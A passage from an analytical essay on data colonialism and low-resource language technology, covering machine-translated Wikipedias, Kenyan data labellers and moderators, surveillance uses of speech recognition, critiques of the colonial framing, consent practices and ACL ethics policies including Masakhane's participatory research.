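Languages with little text online are also vulnerable to machine translation errors. An editor who doesn't speak a small language can paste an English article into a translation tool and publish the result on that language's Wikipedia. As with the French messages in Cree characters, the mistakes can then enter the training data of the next system. The risk is high because Wikipedia is usually among the cleanest sources available to crawlers, and for some languages it is nearly the only large one.

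In 2025 the journalist Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that volunteers working on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, the administrator of the Greenlandic edition, found that hardly any of its contributors spoke Greenlandic. One article listed Canada's population as 41. Wehr asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

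The volunteers' figures are estimates, but an earlier audit shows how easily bad text gets into training data. In 2022 Julia Kreutzer and a large group of colleagues, many of them speakers of the languages concerned, checked samples from 205 collections of web text, each in a different language or language pair. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text. Some of the bad text was machine translation, and some was in the wrong language.

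People have done similar damage without AI. In 2020 Scots speakers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on the Scots Wikipedia, largely by giving English words a Scottish spelling. The Cebuano Wikipedia, in a language of the Philippines, has about six million articles because a Swedish programmer's bot wrote most of them from databases. Researchers who measure a language's online presence by its Wikipedia articles, as Khanna and Li did in part, will greatly overestimate how much Cebuano speakers write.

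Machine-translated text can be useful in training. Engineers often take genuine sentences in a small language, machine-translate them into English, and train a system to translate the clumsy English back into the originals. This works because the engineers know which text is artificial and train the system to produce only the genuine text. A web crawler, however, cannot reliably distinguish machine-translated text from genuine text. It is hard to say how much Wikipedias polluted with machine translation have damaged commercial models, since companies seldom publish what they filter out.

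The remedies do not conflict in this case, because a developer who asked Greenlandic speakers for permission to use their Wikipedia would also have quickly learned that it was not worth using.

### The people who label the text

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, to label examples of abuse for training a filter that would keep such text out of ChatGPT. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. Workers said they read and labelled between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and that some passages described the sexual abuse of children. Sama put the number at 70 and said the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. Sama ended the contract early, in February 2022.

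The legal minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then about $1.52 an hour, so the labellers earned roughly the same as people doing much less distressing office work. Sama's founder, Leila Janah, who died in 2020, had defended this approach to wages by arguing that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. But it is hard to see how paying a few dozen labellers more could have distorted the labour market of a city of more than four million people.

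Better evidence of psychological harm comes from Sama's other large contract, moderating Facebook for much of Africa. Moderators often work in their own languages, so they see violence from home. One of them, a former university science teacher, told Hellerstein (2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*) that he had come across his friends' faces within weeks of starting. In December 2024, lawyers for 185 former moderators filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital. He had examined 144 of the moderators and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in every one. That many diagnoses in one office are a serious matter, but the reports cannot establish how common the disorder is among moderators in general, because the people examined were volunteers with a lawsuit in progress and Kanyanya had no comparison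 group.

The workers have won several court rulings. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, alleging that misleading job advertisements amounted to forced labour, which Sama denied. When Sama stopped doing moderation in 2023, 184 moderators challenged their dismissal. CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages* reports that a judge barred the layoffs and, after Sama stopped paying salaries, ordered it to pay what it owed. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators, but lost on appeal in September 2024. Musambi's *Kenya* (2024) reports that the moderators can now pursue a claim for $1.6 billion. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports a separate case, with a claim worth about $28 million.

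More than 150 moderators for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in May 2023. The Data Labelers Association, another Kenyan group, campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to strict secrecy agreements. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, the association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler (2026) that he used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography and then work a second shift pretending to be an AI companion in sexual chats. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. At one of the group's events, a speaker compared the technology companies to the chartered British company that governed the region before the British state took over.

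Kenya's government has largely sided with the employers. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that tech workers told a court the president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. Thirty-five of them petitioned against a bill that they said favoured the companies. The government wants the jobs, but they can disappear quickly. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). In November it told creditors that it was liquidating and blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026).

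Whether Meta is legally responsible for workers it never formally employed matters more after Sama's collapse, because a liquidated contractor may have little left to pay them. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that supports the workers, is now asking for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026). Campaigners are also pursuing parent companies in their home countries. In September 2026, a French union and two Kenyan groups sent a formal notice to Teleperformance, a large French outsourcing company, over the treatment of its Kenyan staff, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

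Of these harms, the treatment of labellers best fits the definition of extraction, because they had little say in the work and received a small share of what the client paid for it. But OpenAI was buying cheap labour from fluent English speakers, not data on Kenyan languages. Control over Swahili recordings would not have helped Sama's staff, who needed higher pay, shorter exposure to violent material, and an employer or client they could hold responsible.

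### Too few people to check the answers

Labelling in small languages faces a different problem, a shortage of qualified people. Marivate argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) that developers can extend models to new languages much faster than anyone can find people to judge the results. Older systems did narrow tasks that software could mark against a set answer, but a chatbot's advice on a fever has to be judged by someone who can tell whether it is accurate, natural and polite. For many languages, only a handful of people have both the language skills and the training to do this.

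Marivate counts about 2,144 languages in Africa. At least 150 have some speech recognition, 64 appear in a major test of language models, and 20 have a regional model built for them. A company can therefore advertise support for a language in which nobody has properly tested its product. His paper is a selective review by a leading member of the African NLP community. It helps explain the bottleneck but has no new data on pay or hours with which to measure it.

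Few people can label or check data in languages such as Quechua, yet this work is often unpaid, probably because companies can skip it. Clients who need an English filter have to pay someone, though wages stay low because Nairobi has many qualified applicants. But a client who neglects Quechua loses few customers, so the few people who could check its Quechua have little bargaining power. One Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that when her group or its members contacted Google, the company suggested that they volunteer. A lecturer in Peru said that experts and community members were willing to label data for free, but that it took months because nobody could decently rush them.

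More evaluation would make products safer for speakers, but it would also take more of their time. Unless companies pay them for that time, fixing the shortage of evaluation will add to the extraction.

### Listening in

American defence and intelligence agencies paid for some of the largest early projects on low-resource languages. IARPA's Babel programme, which ran from 2012 to 2016, had research teams build systems to search telephone conversations for keywords. In the last round, the teams had a week to build one for a language they had not known in advance. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started LORELEI in 2015 to pull names, places and urgent needs out of text within a day of an emergency. Its test languages included Uyghur and Tigrinya.

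The agencies had a plausible humanitarian case for LORELEI. After the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, Microsoft built a Haitian Creole translator in less than five days to help relief workers. But software used to find a trapped family in a stream of messages can also be used to find a dissident. No public evidence ties either programme to a particular abuse, though intelligence agencies would be unlikely to publish such evidence.

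In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that police in Xinjiang, the home region of China's Uyghurs, were collecting recordings of people's voices. The Chinese company iFlytek had helped the security ministry develop a system to recognise targeted voices in phone calls, and had speech technology for Uyghur and Tibetan. The United States put iFlytek on a trade blacklist in 2019 over its alleged role in repression in Xinjiang. There is stronger evidence that the technology existed and that police collected voices than there is for how many people they detained as a result.

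Germany's asylum office has used dialect recognition since 2017 to help check where applicants come from. An applicant describes a picture over the telephone for a couple of minutes, and the software estimates how likely the speech is to belong to each of several dialects. The office has put the error rate for Arabic at about 15%. At that rate, about 150 of every 1,000 Syrians who told the truth about their origins would get a result that cast doubt on their story. Officials say the result is only one indication among others, but a tired caseworker may find a percentage hard to ignore.

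More recordings of Syrian dialects would probably reduce those errors, but they would also give the office a reason to trust the software more and extend it to other languages. A speech recogniser for Uyghur poses the same problem more dangerously, because the technology that lets an elderly woman dictate a message also lets police search calls. Uyghur families in Istanbul might want it to work well even though their relatives in Kashgar might be safer if it did not work at all.

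## What are the main objections, and how are they answered?

Many critics of the colonial argument dislike the technology companies as much as its supporters do. They object to the word "colonialism", or to what it leads people to overlook. Others dispute more of the argument itself, saying that markets explain the pattern or that neglect is a greater threat to a language community than scraping.

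### Conquest and copying

Segura and Waisbord, who study media activism in Latin America, object to the word "colonialism" in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship* (2019). They write that colonialism is "unthinkable without violence", meaning the seizure of land and people by physical force. Companies get data by devious means, but they have no armies or slaves. Segura and Waisbord also think it goes too far to compare terms of service to the Spanish demand known as the Requerimiento. A town that refused the demand could expect war and enslavement, while someone who refuses an app's terms only loses access to the app. They prefer the terms "data extractivism" or "data exploitation".

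In *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, Tuck and Yang (2012) argue that decolonisation means returning Indigenous land and life, not improving schools or research methods. They worry that using the word loosely lets a university "decolonise" its reading list and feel it has made amends while keeping the land. One version of this, which they call "colonial equivocation", treats everyone as colonised, so nobody counts as a settler. Couldry and Mejias are open to this objection, because counting the Reddit user in Ohio among the colonised makes it easy to forget that his house may stand on land that settlers took from the Shawnee. *Critiques of Data Colonialism* (2024) reports a related complaint, that the concept of data colonialism hides how differently data power affects a Western consumer and a data worker in a former colony.

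In *Against Decolonisation*, the Nigerian philosopher Táíwò (2022) argues that "decolonisation" should refer only to the process by which a colony becomes self-governing. He objects to the wider demand that former colonies give up whatever carries a trace of the colonial past. He thinks this demand treats the colonised as people who could never take something foreign and make it their own. One of his counterexamples is jùjú, the Yoruba popular music of King Sunny Ade, in which musicians adopted the electric guitar, the accordion and the Hawaiian guitar. Táíwò accepts that colonialism explains some things, but he argues that anyone who blames it must specify how it enters the explanation and why that explanation is better than the alternatives.

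Alejandro Mayoral Baños answers the first two complaints in a chapter of *Resisting Data Colonialism* (Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023). His title, "Data colonialism is not a metaphor", echoes Tuck and Yang's. He finds a digital counterpart for each of Quijano's four areas of colonial control: state surveillance for authority; a handful of firms that own the cables, servers and data for the economy; male-dominated design for gender; and the dominance of Western voices online for knowledge. The parallels are real, but they don't show that the digital forms of control grew out of the colonial ones, since Hollywood would also fit most of the four areas.

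Couldry and Mejias have a better reply. They point out that colonisers themselves came to rely less on physical force and more on law and supposedly scientific data collection, and they argue that the lack of force today is only another change of method. They are right about the method, but they leave out the force that made it possible. Grierson's officials could collect word lists peacefully because an army had already settled who governed India. No comparable force backs a web crawler, so Segura and Waisbord have the stronger argument about ordinary users of ordinary websites.

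Indigenous languages are different because the conquest did take place. Settlers took Māori and Lakota land, and schools suppressed the languages, so "colonial" literally describes these peoples' situation when a company uses their recordings. Tuck and Yang's own definitions support this. They describe "external colonialism" as the removal of "fragments of Indigenous worlds" to enrich the colonisers, and their examples include spices, tea and genetic material. An archive of elders' stories would fit on that list. Tuck and Yang object to people who talk about decolonising without returning anything.

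Language also does fairly well on Táíwò's test. He recalls a week when pupils from Cotonou, in what is now Benin, stayed at his school in Ibadan, Nigeria. The hosts practised their French and the visitors their English, until they discovered on the last evening that nearly all of them were Yoruba and could have spoken their own language all week. Táíwò writes that he has little room to disagree with Ngũgĩ on the importance of language.

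Two other critics suggest more careful ways to use the idea. Halpern, in a 2026 commentary, accepts that data systems have colonial roots but asks writers to trace particular colonial regimes and archives instead of comparing empires and platforms in general. Arun (2025), in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, broadly sympathizes with Couldry and Mejias but finds that their image of a land grab conflicts with their own view that data has no raw form. Datasets sort people into categories that somebody chose, and she compares the harm to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. Her comparison fits the disputes over Mapudungun spelling better than any comparison to theft.

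Writers should name the colonial history involved if they can. Otherwise, "extraction" is the better term. The case for asking permission doesn't depend on which term they use.

### Do markets explain the pattern?

A company that adds a language pays most of the cost before the product has any users. The product is profitable if the number of speakers, multiplied by the extra revenue each would bring in per year, exceeds its annual cost. Suppose that cost is $1 million. A language with 300,000 rich speakers worth an extra $10 each would bring in $3 million, so the company would build the product. A language with 30 million poor speakers worth an extra two cents each would bring in $600,000, so it wouldn't. These figures are invented, but they show how a company with no colonial attitudes could serve Icelandic before Igbo.

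Segura and Waisbord make a version of this argument from the left. In 2015 only 54.4% of people in Latin America used the internet, and access was spreading mainly among the better off. They argue that companies bent on turning everybody into data would have connected the rest, but companies ignore people they can't profit from. Sadowski, in *The extended universe of uneven datafication*, likewise asks how theories of this kind can account for people and places that nobody turns into data. Couldry and Mejias reply that American companies have worked hard to extend connections in poorer countries, through schemes such as Facebook's Free Basics, which offered a small set of websites without data charges. But a company that pays to connect people may expect v to rise.

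Falling costs also support the economic view. *Omnilingual ASR* notes that wide coverage in speech recognition had long seemed too expensive. One large model can reuse much of what it has learned from other languages, which lowers F for each language added. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Omnilingual ASR brings speech recognition to 1600 languages*, users can also add a language by supplying a few transcribed recordings, without retraining the model. Coverage then grew very quickly, as the formula predicts, without any visible change in who held power.

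The weak point in this economic explanation is that it takes people's language habits as given, when colonial history helps to explain them. A lawyer in Lagos who speaks Igbo at home probably already uses her bank's app, her search engine and her chatbot in English. An Igbo version would earn the companies almost nothing extra from her, although she has money to spend. She works in English because British rule made it the language of the courts and secondary schools, and Nigerian governments kept it there. In cases like hers, the economic and colonial explanations are compatible.

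In other cases the economic account is incomplete without politics. Nearly everyone who speaks Breton also speaks French, so v for Breton must be close to zero, yet Breton has as many models as Igbo. The likely reasons are public money and the work of enthusiasts.

A middle position comes from Latin America. In *Critical data studies with Latin America*, Valente and Grohmann (2024) want to go beyond the data colonialism frame by drawing on the region's own thinkers, including the dependency theorists. In the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch's 1949 version of dependency theory, countries that export raw materials and import manufactured goods fall behind because the prices of raw materials tend to fall relative to those of manufactured goods. A country that supplies text and cheap labelling and buys back AI services is in a similar position. This explains lasting inequality through trade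 without having to call the trade a conquest. The explanation should be testable by comparing what a country earns from data and labelling with what it pays for AI, but nobody seems to have done this for language.

Markets probably explain most of why some languages get products and others don't, which weakens the claim that colonial history is the main cause. But they do not justify taking text without asking, because a seller in an ordinary market can refuse an offer, and the writers on a Yoruba news site never received one.

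### Exploited or ignored?

Many people who work on neglected languages think being left out of AI is worse than being exploited by it. The economist Joan Robinson made a similar point in 1962, when she wrote that the misery of being exploited by capitalists was nothing compared to "the misery of not being exploited at all". A nurse who can dictate notes in Hausa benefits today, and a principle about who owns recordings does nothing for her patients. If AI systems don't support her language, its speakers will also have one more reason to switch to English.

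The largest companies have built programmes on this view:

| Programme | What it does | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| No Language Left Behind (Meta, 2022) | Translates text | 200 languages |
| 1,000 Languages Initiative (Google, 2022) | Aims at models for the 1,000 most spoken languages | Google Translate added 110 languages in June 2024, for a total of 243 |
| Massively Multilingual Speech (Meta, 2023) | Recognises and synthesises speech | More than 1,100 languages |
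| Omnilingual ASR (Meta, 2025) | Recognises speech | More than 1,600 languages |

Meta says its 2025 model transcribes 500 languages that no AI system had transcribed before. It released the model under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. According to Slator's *What is Meta's Omnilingual ASR*, the company says health workers in Nigerian community clinics already use the model to transcribe Hausa, but Meta's account includes no figures on how many clinics do so or whether patients are better off.

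Quality varies a great deal between languages. According to a report on *Omnilingual ASR*, the model meets its target of getting fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages, which leaves about 350 that miss it. The target is also not very demanding. At a 10% error rate, about 41% of five-letter words would contain a mistake if mistakes fell at random. The real share would be lower because mistakes tend to cluster, but a nurse using a transcript would still have to check the dose.

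Demand for language technology comes from speakers of marginalised languages as well as from technology companies in California. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, exists largely to bring African languages into NLP. In 2023 the Mexican computational linguist Manuel Mager and his colleagues asked community leaders, teachers and language activists about machine translation for Indigenous languages of the Americas. They found wide support for it, along with a demand that speakers take part in the work. The Cherokee Nation worked with Apple, Google and Microsoft to get its script onto phones and computers. Bird himself acknowledged in 2022 that speakers of languages such as Irish and Zulu want the technology.

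Táíwò's wider philosophy suggests the same conclusion. *For Modernity* (Blog of the APA, 2023), a review of his book, describes him as opposing a politics of purity that treats modernity as the property of the West and so leaves Africa no room for it. On Táíwò's view, a Yoruba speech recogniser can be as Yoruba as jùjú.

### Bird's 500 and 6,500

Bird answers that the companies are offering most communities the wrong thing. *Must NLP be Extractive?* (Bird, 2024) divides the world's languages into about 500 "institutional" ones, which have standard spellings, schools and written records, and about 6,500 oral ones. Speakers of an oral language don't look things up in it, because they can ask an elder. They deal with outsiders in a contact language, such as Aboriginal English or a regional form of Spanish. Bird thinks translation and speech recognition should aim at contact languages, which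 current systems often handle badly, and that oral languages need different tools. By his numbers, at least 1,100 of the languages in Meta's 2025 model are oral.

His 2022 paper gives the example of a tsunami warning. Software translates it from French into English, a listener in northern Australia puts it into Aboriginal English, and neighbours who know several local languages pass it on. The software only has to get the first step right. Even an accurate translation is not always enough. Villagers on the Indonesian island of Flores who followed an instruction to run to higher ground could have died in a landslide.

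Bird also describes a tool he thinks suits an oral language. At Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people in Arnhem Land, eight residents took him on the same walk past 18 places, including a spring, a helipad and the founder's grave, and explained each one in Kunwinjku. The recordings last about 100 minutes. Newcomers can play them on a phone at each place, and are meant to ask the residents about anything still unclear. People were keen to take part, partly because nobody had to write. Kunwinjku had recently gained a standard spelling, which had made them ashamed of their mistakes.

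That detail weakens one of the larger claims for Meta's system. VentureBeat's *Meta returns to open source AI with Omnilingual ASR models* reports that the system could in principle extend to 5,400 languages, roughly every spoken language with a known script. Kunwinjku has a script, but a perfect transcript is of little use to someone who doesn't read the language. The transcript would be more useful to a teacher searching an archive of old recordings, a use Bird passes over rather quickly.

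Bird's division of languages is less tidy than his numbers make it look. His opening example is a woman in Switzerland who wants to learn recipes from her grandmother in Nigeria. An African scholar had suggested a translation app, and Bird asked which of more than 20 Yoruba dialects it would speak and how it would handle ingredients that have no English name. The scholar conceded there was a problem. But Yoruba has newspapers, novels and university departments, so it must be one of the 500. The example shows that an app is a poor substitute for learning from a grandmother in any language, including those 500.

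Another objection is that advising people to keep the local language for local matters and use the contact language for everything else uncomfortably echoes colonial schooling. Táíwò complains that such schooling left many Africans convinced that their mother tongues are fit for everyday talk and ritual but not for serious thought. Bird would say that he is describing what speakers do, and that they are free to change it. In 2022 he accepted that languages such as Zulu and Haitian Creole have gained written uses with institutional support. The division between the 500 languages and the other 6,500 therefore describes the present, and the speakers on either side should be the ones to change it.

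The argument that excluding a language harms its speakers is strong for Hausa, Tamil or Quechua. Millions of people who speak these languages already encounter worse versions of the technology every day than English speakers do, so Schwartz's advice to stay away rather than risk harm would be bad for them. The argument is weak for a language with a few hundred speakers who haven't asked for the technology. Meta used Bible recordings in four Indigenous languages of Canada to make a product for their speakers without consulting them.

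A company can include a language without extraction by asking speakers and paying them, as Meta did for some of its 2025 recordings. But this takes longer, and if Meta had sought agreement in each of 1,107 languages before 2023, speakers of some of them would probably still be waiting to be included.

### Who can say yes?

If nobody can say who "the community" is, an engineer may reasonably conclude that it has no real right to decide. If a tribal council turns down a speech recogniser, a 25-year-old member who grew up in the city and wants one to practise with could fairly ask who gave the council authority over how she learns her own language. Councils can be unrepresentative, and outsiders can keep looking until they find a leader who will sign. The Mapuche and Lakota disputes both involved members of the community on each side. Large languages have no council at all.

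Doubt about who may consent to the use of a community's recordings does not entitle outsiders to copy them, and is usually a reason for them to wait. Similarly, a dispute among heirs over a house does not give a stranger the right to move in, though the comparison is imperfect because copying a recording leaves the original where it was.

Bird's work at Kabulwarnamyo shows what careful consent can look like. The traditional custodians, the board of the local ranger organisation, the Northern Land Council and his university's ethics committee all approved the research. A senior elder, Dean Yibarbuk, approved the route to make sure it avoided secret and sacred places. Each guide then decided separately whether to take part. Bird explained why he wanted the recordings, asked people not to disclose secret knowledge, paid the standard rate for cultural work and told them they could stop at any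 time. One man was unhappy with his tour and recorded it again.

With several layers of approval, no single person could sign for everybody, and no layer could commit an unwilling guide. But Bird was working with 50 people who knew him well, and he concluded that the only way to be sure how anyone would use the recordings was to keep them private. The objection doesn't address this uncertainty about future use. Even a body with undoubted authority cannot give informed agreement to an open release, because it can't know what people will build with the data in ten years.

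To prepare for No Language Left Behind, Meta's researchers interviewed 44 speakers of low-resource languages, many of them immigrants in the United States and Europe. The interviews may have improved the product, but nobody had appointed these 44 people to consent on behalf of the speakers of the 200 languages it covers.

Much of the difficulty goes away once it is clear what the permission is for. A speaker can decide how her own voice is used, and the people who run a community archive can decide whether an outsider may copy all of it, but nobody can reasonably claim a veto over a language itself. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre, which leads the revival of palawa kani, came close to claiming one when it asked Wikipedia to take down its article on the language. The Wikimedia Foundation refused, arguing that copyright does not extend to a whole language. The centre had good reasons for its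 distrust, but the foundation was right, because agreeing would have let one organisation stop others from describing a language.

A harder case arises when a community member wants to give recordings of herself to a project that her council has rejected. She should normally be free to share them if the words are her own, but not if they belong to a ceremony or to another family. The council can advise her against it, but if it could forbid her to share her own speech, it would have more power over her than most governments have over their citizens.

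A collective veto was already doubtful for large languages like Javanese, and this objection limits it for small ones too. The veto still covers archives, secret material and identifiable voices, which were at stake in most of the disputes over recordings.

### Empires outside the West

An account in which the West takes and the rest lose does not fit much of the world. Ethiopia escaped lasting European rule, but its emperors kept Oromo, the language of the country's largest ethnic group, out of schools and print until the 1974 revolution. The Qing dynasty conquered what is now Xinjiang in the 1750s. India's national language programme, Bhashini, started in 2022 with the 22 languages listed in the constitution. These include Sanskrit, which fewer than 25,000 people named as their mother tongue in the 2011 census, but not Bhili, which more than 10 million named. In 2025 another ministry released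 a translator, Adi Vaani, that covers Bhili.

Chinese developers also use text from all over the world. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, covers 119 languages and dialects, and a Hausa journalist has no more say over its training data than over OpenAI's.

Couldry and Mejias report that in 2017 the sociologist Antonio Casilli warned of a "neocolonialism pitfall", in which writers treat any unequal relation between countries as colonial and cast formerly colonised countries as victims without agency. Segura and Waisbord warn against treating "the South" as if it had a fixed essence. They point out that Latin American data activists draw on European and American legal traditions as well as local ones, and that many of their groups are chapters of international organisations. Calzati, in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, accuses Couldry and Mejias of treating colonialism in the same way, and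 uses the example of China to argue that the picture is more complicated.

Supporters of the colonial argument have partly taken this criticism into account. In his introduction to *Resisting Data Colonialism*, Couldry assigns India, Israel and several European countries smaller roles than the United States and China. Mayoral Baños also includes Beijing, but attributes its outlook to European ideologies of extraction. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the Qing conquest, and it implies that Chinese officials have no ideas of their own, which is the kind of mistake Táíwò complains about.

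This objection applies less to the older theory. Quijano developed the idea of coloniality in Peru, where a Spanish-speaking elite still dominated Quechua and Aymara speakers long after independence in the 1820s. Tuck and Yang mention Chinese colonialism in Tibet to show that socialist states build settler empires too. Both accounts focus on the relation between a community and whoever governs it or takes from it, who may live in the same country.

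This also changes the remedy. Governments often respond to foreign technology companies by claiming national control over data, but that would put Tibetan recordings in the hands of the Chinese state. In *The politics of data justice*, Akbari (2025) criticises proposals for fairer data because they rely on participation and give little attention to authoritarian states, where people cannot freely take part. In 2018 a Chinese court sentenced Tashi Wangchuk, a Tibetan shopkeeper, to five years in prison after he campaigned for schooling in Tibetan. If an official body in Lhasa signed a consent form for a Tibetan speech recogniser, a foreign company would learn nothing from it about what Tibetans want.

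### What the objections leave standing

None of these objections refutes the central claim that outsiders should not take a community's recordings or archives without its agreement. The objection about conquest only challenges the use of the word "colonialism", and it mostly fails for Indigenous peoples. The economic objection does refute the claim that colonial history is the main reason some languages get products and others don't.

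The other three objections narrow the argument. Developers should not avoid these languages as a general policy, because that exclusion would leave hundreds of millions of people with worse services. Because members of a community disagree with each other, no one should have a veto over a whole language. The record of non-Western states also shows that we can't assume a national government can speak for its minorities.

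A more serious objection would be that anyone, whether a student or a company training a model, may learn from what other people have published. If so, most scraping of public web pages wrongs nobody, and the only remaining concerns are private archives, broken agreements and imitated voices. None of the critics here defends that position, but AI companies make a very similar argument in court when authors sue them.

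## What have language technology researchers changed?

If outsiders need a community's agreement before they take its recordings or archives, researchers have to plan, fund and publish their work differently. Since 2020, researchers have written many proposals for how to do this, and some projects have followed them. The ACL, the field's main professional body, has been slower to change.

### Schwartz's obligations and the ACL's rules

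The ACL adopted a general code of ethics in 2020. In his 2022 paper, Schwartz asked it to go further and write a policy on research with Indigenous communities, languages and data. He offered four obligations as a start:

| Obligation | What it asks of researchers | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizance | Learn the history of colonisation and the part researchers played in it | A senior researcher teaches newcomers when they first show an interest in Indigenous data |
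| Beneficence | Do work that the community itself sees as a benefit | The project delivers something concrete that the community requested |
| Accountability | Accept the authority of the community's governing body over its language and data | Researchers build the relationship before the project starts, then report to that body regularly |
| Non-maleficence | Do no harm | Researchers examine possible harms well in advance and stay away if they can't avoid them |

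Beneficence is the easiest to check, because the community can say whether it got what it asked for. Accountability is the most demanding. Schwartz compares a community's governing body to a funder such as the US National Science Foundation, but unlike a funder, which can stop the money, a council has nothing to withhold from a researcher who already has the data. That changes only if someone else enforces the council's decisions, for example a conference that rejects papers written without the council's agreement.

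The ACL appears not to have adopted such a policy. The *Code of Conduct* for its 2026 conference still relies on the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 general code. The *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), last revised in September 2025, requires authors to respect licences and obtain informed consent from research participants. It doesn't mention Indigenous peoples, and it leaves authors to work out whether their material needs anyone else's consent.

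The same policy is much stricter about security flaws. Authors who discover a new way to make a model misbehave must try to contact its developer, wait at least 30 days before publishing, and document whom they contacted and when. Language communities have no similar right to notice before a paper uses their stories. The ACL could adapt the rule for community data without much difficulty.

Authors also have to complete a checklist for ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the ACL's conferences. It covers the licences of datasets, the terms of service of scraped websites, and consent from people whose data they use. It also includes a prompt to consider harm to marginalised communities, but it has no question about a community's permission. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, and a "no" is not grounds for rejection.

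A form like this might have made the team that copied the Algonquian dictionary's sentences think about the terms of use. It probably wouldn't have exposed the team, because they described their work as a collaboration and reviewers don't have to check with the supposed collaborators.

One change is that EMNLP, one of the largest NLP conferences, began publishing completed Responsible NLP Checklists with its accepted papers in 2025 (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Jinnath and Zhao analysed 3,214 of these checklists, from papers on every area of NLP, in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026). In the main track, more than half of the authors did not report discussing any risks of their work. When a "no" answer required an explanation, 44.9% of the explanations were blank or no longer than ten words.

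Counting words is a crude test, because a short answer can be a good one. But 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists contained contradictions. Some authors, for example, said they had used no code, data or models and then said they had documented them. If the ACL added a question about community permission, some researchers would answer it carelessly too. Publishing the answers would at least let the community see what researchers had claimed about its permission.

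Linguists have gone slightly further. Since 2019, the Society for the Study of the Indigenous Languages of the Americas (SSILA) has required every abstract for its annual meeting to include a statement on social effects, citing accountability to members of sovereign Indigenous nations. Authors still only have to describe effects, and do not need anyone's permission. Schwartz had suggested that the ACL's interest group on endangered languages, SIGEL, might help draft a policy. In its *Statement of Purpose*, SIGEL supports language revitalisation but also envisages an online portal for sharing datasets, and some communities would want to restrict such sharing.

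### How Masakhane organised translation research

The Masakhane network set out to change who does the research. It began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning meeting, and its name means "we build together" in Zulu. At the five major NLP conferences in 2018, only five of 2,695 affiliations were with African institutions. The network's first paper, *Masakhane* (2020), prioritized building a community of researchers over building datasets.

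Masakhane wanted speakers of a language to take part in every stage of building a translation system for it. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*. A translation system depends on people who write texts, translate them, select and check them for a dataset, train a model and judge its output. For a language such as Fon, spoken in Benin, the people at the later stages often can't read the language, so they miss garbled spelling and sentences paired with the wrong translation.

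It set no entry requirements and gave nobody a fixed role. Someone who wanted school materials in her own language could find texts, follow a tutorial to train a model on Google's online computing service, and then judge the translations. Members worked through Slack and weekly video meetings, shared notes for anyone who missed a week, and voted on the agenda. Experienced researchers abroad taught machine learning and learned about the languages in return.

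Within a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined the network. People at African universities, South Africa's parliament, Translators without Borders, Google and Amazon co-wrote the paper. The first name in its byline is ∀, the mathematical symbol for "for all", which stands for the whole community. The network produced new translation datasets and benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and speakers judged the translation output for about a third of them.

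Masakhane's experience is good evidence that open recruitment works and that people without formal training can do original research. Nekoto and colleagues measured success by participants, languages, publications and the health of the community, so their results don't show whether the translations helped anyone outside the network. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of respondents said that Masakhane had helped them find mentors or collaborators, but people who had stopped participating were probably less likely to answer.

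Participation did not settle who owned the text either. Masakhane, a network of African volunteers, ran into the same problem as the companies. Many of the early models were trained on JW300, a large collection of translations that the Jehovah's Witnesses had made for missionary work. The organisation's terms of use forbade text mining, and it refused when Masakhane asked for permission.

Masakhane has since become a funded institution as well as a network of volunteers. In July 2025 Google announced $3 million for the Masakhane African Languages Hub, to support open data and tools in more than 40 languages. Whitehead (2026), in *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*, reports on another programme, which funds projects in areas such as health, farming and justice. These are sensible priorities, but Masakhane's members used to vote on what to discuss, and such grants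 shift some of the choice of topics from speakers to funders.

### What communities and researchers ask for

Several researchers have tried to find out what speakers want before building anything. In 2022 Zoey Liu and three colleagues published the views of academics and of language teachers, elders and fluent speakers from Indigenous communities. The languages they discussed included Seneca, a North American Indigenous language with only a handful of fluent speakers. A Seneca teacher may need help with lessons long before a translation system would be useful. Elsewhere in the Americas, Manuel Mager and his colleagues found wide support for machine translation in their 2023 interviews.

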